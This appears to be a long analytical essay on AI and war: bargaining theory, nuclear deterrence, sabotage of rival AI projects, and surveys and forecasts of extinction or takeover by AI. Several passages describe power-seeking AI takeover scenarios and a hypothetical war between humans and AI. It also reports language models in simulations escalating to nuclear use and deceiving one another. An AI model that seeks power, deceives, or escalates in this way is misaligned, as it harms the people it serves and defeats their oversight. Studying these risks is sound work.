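As Fearon points out in his paper on AGI, a state that would almost certainly lose a war still has a strong bargaining position if it can destroy most of what the winner wants. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by countries many times richer. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another, so fear of coming second does not justify an attack.

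AI would change this only if it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used or stop nearly every warhead in flight. Fearon thinks it could do neither reliably. An attacker would have to find every submarine, bomber and mobile launcher at about the same moment, and thousands of machines would have to work correctly in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or hide bombs abroad in advance.

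His argument depends partly on the defender having time to take these measures. They could take years, and a sudden acceleration in AI might not leave that long. Some of them, such as scattering weapons more widely, would increase the risk of accidents. Mueller and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also point out that a state could strike first because it wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent.

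In the example, that fear could lead A to start a war that destroys 90% of everything. Suppose A thinks B's AI will soon let B win without losses, leaving A with nothing in later years. An even split this year is then worth 0.5 in total to A, while the war is worth 0.6. B could still prevent the attack by offering A more than 60% of this year's pot, if B realised how frightened A was.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors skimp on safety. Openness would help prevent bluffing and mistaken estimates, but in the ten-year example A attacks because it can foresee what will happen.

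### De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005), predicted a preventive war between movements instead of states. His "artilects" are machines trillions of trillions of times as capable as people. Cosmists want to build them as the next step in evolution, Terrans fear that they would exterminate humanity, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans decide that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking everyone, and that they must act before the machines are too strong. They seize control of a world government and start the killing, but the Cosmists have anticipated the attack and armed themselves, and billions die in the war that follows.

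De Garis gets this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If we take 75 million for the Second World War, the toll rose 75-fold between 1815 and 1945. Another 75-fold rise over the next 130 years would mean 5.6 billion deaths in 2075. But three wars are far too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing it.

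De Garis also assumes that a difference of opinion will produce two armies. When he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split about evenly. But people who disagree in a lecture hall do not have separate territories or arsenals, and many can see both sides. He was trying to build an artificial brain himself, and in the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he calls himself both a Cosmist and a Terran.

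The timing matters too, because De Garis imagined a world government by mid-century and a war fought with weapons from near the century's end. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, there would be no world government to seize, and existing states would fight with roughly the weapons they have now. He did foresee that the American and Chinese defence ministries would each refuse to fall behind, but he used this mainly to explain why nobody would stop building the machines. That rivalry now seems a more likely cause of war than a dispute about evolution.

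### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might keep one another from seeking dominance through AI, an idea it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The three compare the idea to nuclear deterrence and deny that they are calling for attacks.

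In the ten-year example, sabotage would help by preventing the shift in power. If A could always set B's AI back, B would never become strong enough to break its promise, so A would have no reason to go to war.

However, it's unclear what should trigger the sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no agreed sign distinguishes a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model, and a software explosion could happen inside existing data centres. Suppose a government reviews its rival's progress every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly deciding that the rival is making a bid for dominance. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 70%.

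Sabotage could also escalate. Mueller, who discusses attacks on AI projects in general, notes that the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The victim might blame the wrong country or respond on a larger scale. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because it might be willing to lose its own weaker AI projects to cripple the leader's. If governments announced exactly what they would not tolerate, rivals could safely do anything short of it.

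*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on making its AI industry harder to cripple and on avoiding disaster whichever way the race goes. Reassurance addresses the cause of the ten-year war most directly, but it would have to be substantial. After an even split this year, A would need to expect about 48% of the pot in every later year for peace to be worth more than attacking, and B would have to keep sharing after it became strong enough to refuse.

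### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could influence the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even if safeguards keep it from launching them itself. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Better analysis by AI might prevent such false alarms, but an officer with a few minutes to decide might also find it harder to overrule a system that was usually right and gave persuasive reasons.

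In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and it leaves governments free to let AI interpret warnings and recommend a response. Governments also have some reason to automate more because, as Mueller observes, a threat to retaliate is most believable if no human has to carry it out.

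Experiments with language models give little reason to trust their advice in a crisis. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models in simulated nuclear crises. The models planned ahead and tried to deceive one another, but the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain them, and none chose to give way. The models may have treated these exercises as games, and neither study shows that any government would follow such advice.

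### How many people could die

In the largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war, hunger kills more people than the explosions do. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The resulting nuclear winter would last for years and affect the whole world, so people would starve even in countries that took no part in the war.

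Xia and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. In the second year after the war, China would produce about 14% less food energy from its main crops and sea fishing in the smallest case and almost 99% less in the largest. They found that measures such as wasting less food would make little difference.

Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these results with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect a nuclear war to produce less soot, spread it less widely and have milder effects. The estimate for the United States and Russia assumes about 4,400 nuclear explosions over cities, but China, the more likely opponent in a war over AI, had only about 600 warheads in 2025. Such a war could still cause mass death, because the estimate of more than 2 billion deaths assumes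 only about 250 explosions.

A war that killed three-quarters of today's population would leave about 2 billion people alive, and RAND's researchers thought nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Nuclear war therefore fits mass death with survivors much better than most AI takeover scenarios do, since in those the AI usually has reason either to keep nearly everyone alive or to leave no one who could resist it. The survivors of a war over superintelligence would have lost much of their industry, probably including the factories that make advanced chips, so the war could delay superintelligence by decades.

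This route requires very little of AI, but a government would have to attack, the conflict would have to become nuclear, and both sides would have to keep firing at cities.

### War between people and AI

Goldstein applies the same bargaining theory to a war between people and AI systems of roughly human power, since a much stronger AI would have no need to bargain. He thinks both causes of war would be unusually strong. No such war has happened, so neither side could learn from experience, and many people might refuse to believe that a machine they thought of as a tool could win. AI would also keep improving, so people might want to attack before it became too strong, and an AI that expected this might strike first.

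Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself. This complicates the earlier inequality, p − m > c, in which an AI has less reason to seize power when it can achieve more by cooperating. People could offer the AI a large share of what it wants, but it would know that they might retrain it next year.

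Goldstein also fears that such a war would be hard to limit. He gives each side the following payoffs.

| Your choice | The other side limits the war | The other side fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight without limits | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If x is the chance that the other side shows restraint, limiting the war is worth 0.4x and fighting without limits is worth 0.1 + 0.2x. Restraint is the better choice only if x is above one half. Human enemies can sometimes be that confident because each side has cities and civilians, and can spare the other's in the hope of saving its own. An AI might have neither, and its data centres could be inside human cities.

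His remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, encouraging trade, and giving AI systems political rights or even a territory such as Antarctica. A border would give both sides an obvious place to stop fighting. But land and property would also make the AI stronger, which could cause the shift in power he most fears. Limiting its growth avoids this problem, but would work only if rival countries accepted the limits too.

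### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks about AI and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks were due by November. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would disclose.

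Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested using the channel when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country, or when an accidental cyberattack shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before they notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

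The attack on Hugging Face shows why a channel could be useful. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, China might have thought the US government ordered it, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same explanation, so China would also need a way to check it.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In the remarks Sputnik reported, he did not mention any limit on AI development or say whether the meeting planned for November had taken place. Chris McGuire, a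 former National Security Council official, had already told a panel that the September agreement might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

Warnings can prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding, but not one that starts because a government correctly expects its rival to become much stronger. Preventing the second kind of war would take limits that each side could check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that checking is especially hard with AI, because civilian and military systems can be almost identical and inspectors would see too many commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI easy to recognise, such as distinct hardware. These standards would make weapons easier to count, but would not slow the civilian research that a rival might fear most.

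## How likely researchers and forecasters think these outcomes are

People who worry about AI often sum up the danger as a single probability, called p(doom). According to Axios, some use it to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The meaning can also shift when people repeat a number. In November 2026, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said the median view in a survey of AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey had asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so the figure could include outcomes in which humanity survives under an AI dictator.

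### Estimates by outcome

A panel of AI experts answered questions in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. The tournament's participants were experts on AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", who had done very well at predicting political events. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

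The personal estimates come from Paul Christiano in 2023 and, more recently, from five other researchers: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic; AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Nanda's estimate is from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Irving's and Williams's.

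| Event | Deadline | Condition | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | Tournament, 2022 (historical) | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| The same | 2100 | Slow AI progress up to 2030 | Expert panel, 2026 | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress up to 2030 | Expert panel, 2026 | 10% |
| Most people die | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete | None | Christiano, 2023 (historical) | 20% |
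| Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Tournament, 2022 (historical) | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | None | Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | None | Hinton, 2026 | About 10% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Not stated | None | Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Not stated | None | Irving | About 50% |
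| Extinction caused by AI | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Williams, 2026 | 70% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | None | AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI takeover | Not stated | None | Christiano, 2023 (historical) | 22% |

Christiano's estimates vary widely with the outcome in question. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building such powerful AI. That total included 22 points for an AI takeover, 9 for most people dying in some other way, and 15 for other disasters such as a permanent dystopia. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die in those ten years, so most people would survive the period in more than half of the scenarios that make up the 46%, weighted by probability. He regarded all these numbers as rough guesses that could change from one day to the next.

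He still treats loss of control and mass death as separate outcomes. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

In the expert panel's forecasts, rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, while slow progress means it is still a capable assistant. If these two scenarios are treated as equally likely and everything in between is ignored, the 2% estimate for slow progress and the 10% estimate for rapid progress average to 6%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15%, so AI would account for most of the risk. Some panellists thought smaller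 disasters would force governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The panel also forecast the spread of authoritarian rule, an outcome closer to subjugation. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same.

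Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But they could count an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, about an 800th of the threshold for mass death, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if no one died.

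### What surveys of researchers show

For its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 responses went into the analysis. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but respondents disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

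The low response rate matters because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. If only a quarter of those who did not reply would have given an answer that high, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. The survey could also understate concern, because it probably missed many researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues and employ some of the most alarmed people.

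Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume AI could outperform humans at every task. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The question behind the 10% figure refers only to "future AI advances", so it does not contain the assumption Dietterich objected to. But he has a point about wording, because researchers in the latest survey expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2098 that machines could do every occupation.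 If wording can change an estimate by 56 years, it could easily affect estimates of the probability of extinction too.

People who choose to attend events about AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose average estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% by 2100. Many of them know a great deal about the subject, but they also attend because they think the risk is high.

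The news outlet Cybernews ran a newer survey on 1–9 October 2026, after a month of public alarm. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The same person could give both answers, since expecting a good outcome doesn't rule out a one in ten chance of a catastrophe.

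### Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in a post that had more than 110 million views within days. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but was caught in a race.

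The story became much bigger when Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He thought current chatbots posed little danger but worried about superintelligence created by AI improving itself.

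Hinton told the BBC that week that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said nobody knows how to estimate it. In August he had told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun agrees that these numbers are guesses but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and a warning that AI might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Such a warning might frighten politicians into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Coxon had said in his post that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

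A company can profit from a true warning, so the charge does not show that the estimate is wrong. The charge also fits the facts poorly. Hubinger told potential investors that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. Hinton had been giving similar numbers for years, and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey owned no Anthropic shares. Still, readers have good reason to give more weight to estimates from people who gain nothing from them.

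### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these estimates are given without showing how they were calculated. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns show what the overall probability would be if one of these probabilities were ten percentage points higher or lower and the others stayed the same.

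| Premise | Probability | Total if higher | Total if lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would affect those plans | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
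| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

The original total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. None of the premises says how many people die. The fifth is about losing power, and the sixth is a judgement that losing it would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future. The first five give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. If a quarter of those cases ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates for takeovers, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 1.4%.

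Changing one probability by ten points has little effect on the final estimate, but the effects multiply when several change in the same direction. If the first five were all ten points higher, the estimate would be 12%, and if all were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Many people would struggle to say whether their own probability for the third premise was 30% or 50%, so they can't use the calculation to tell whether the risk is 2% or 12%. Carlsmith's own high-end figures gave about 40%.

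In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the change, because the total would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain and the others kept their original values. If he was still using the same argument, he must have become more pessimistic about how hard it is to build safe AI systems, whether AI systems would seek power, or whether people could stop them. Someone today who thinks the first two premises have more or less come true but agrees with the rest of his 2021 figures would put the total at about 9.9%.

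Long chains like this can make the final estimate too low. People are often reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step pulls the total down. If six steps each had a true probability of 97%, the total would be 83%, but a cautious person who gave each one 85% would get 38%. People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. By the time AI had done $1 trillion of damage while seeking power, we would have learned a lot about how hard it was to control, and that should change our estimate for the next step. Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy.

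Carlsmith acknowledged these problems and added a version with fewer premises. He also described his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. But shorter arguments have the opposite problem, because readers of a single vivid scenario can overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also suspected that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

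A participant in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that cautious published figures anchor readers to the lowest number in a range. For example, in 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 to 10%, but the participant believed most specialists would have said more than 10%.

### Reference classes

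Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it. There is no base rate for superhuman AI, so Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several kinds of event that resemble its arrival in some way. He asked how often each had led to something like extinction, and what share of resources the newcomer came to control. The main averages for a 50-year period were as follows.

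| Comparison | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies compared with individuals | – | 20% |
| Earlier threatening or major inventions | 3.9% | 14% |

Humans wiped out as many as two-thirds of the large animals in some places soon after arriving, but most species still exist. Governments and companies control a large share of the world's wealth, and most people under them are alive.

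For earlier inventions, he had to estimate a chance of extinction from a record with no extinctions in it. His method starts as if half an extinction and half a survival had already happened, so that after n inventions the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The chance is 4.5% with ten threatening inventions and 0.6% with 80, so the result depends on how many inventions someone decides to call threatening. It also doesn't account for the fact that nobody would be around to record an invention that killed everyone.

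Across all the comparisons, Freitas-Groff estimated a 0.01% to 17% chance of extinction by 2070, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. He estimated a 5% to 60% chance that AI will control the resources people now have, with averages from 16% to 26%. He concluded that AI is much more likely to gain control than to kill everyone.

The conclusion fits the other evidence that control is easier than extermination, but the numbers behind it are weak. In the comparison with intelligent species, which is closest to the usual argument about AI, the two averages are almost the same, so the gap comes from the other comparisons. Freitas-Groff also treats a share of resources as a probability. A certainty that an AI economy would own 20% of the world scores the same as a 20% chance that AI would own everything, although only AI owning everything would be a takeover. Two of the averages in his summary fall outside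 the range of the figures being averaged, so some of the arithmetic must be wrong. He calls the exercise rough and recommends it only as a starting point.

### How much the numbers are worth

Many forecasters have a poor record on AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. The superforecasters also gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a single year by 2070. Much of their optimism may come from thinking that powerful AI is very unlikely to arrive. Dividing their 0.4% chance of extinction by 3.75% gives about 11%, so they may have considered such AI quite dangerous if it did arrive. This calculation is crude because the two estimates have deadlines 30 years apart. Pessimists have also been wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth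 century, and AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted.

Similar answers from different people are weaker evidence than independent answers would be, because many of these people read the same essays and talk to one another. Mother Jones describes those who fear extinction as a small world in which two of the most influential forecasters, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. Language models are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers typically answered 10% to the AI Impacts question, twice the median among the people AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The models had learned from text in which people often say 10%, so their answers were far from independent. A round number like 10% may also just mean "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

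Heidy Khlaaf's objection that nobody could disprove the extinction scenario also applies to the probabilities. Waiting a decade wouldn't settle whether Hubinger's 10% forecast of extinction in that time was right, because the forecast already gives survival a 90% chance, and nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened.

Survival would still be some evidence about these forecasts. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction and another gives 1%. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so surviving multiplies the odds in favour of the first person's view by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is almost no change. If the first person had said 70%, surviving would multiply those odds by 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3. Williams's 70% could therefore look much less plausible in three years if humanity survives. But it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown,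 so either would leave it untested.

Forecasters can also make checkable predictions about nearer events. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. Getting such questions right would show that a forecaster understands AI companies and governments, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% one.
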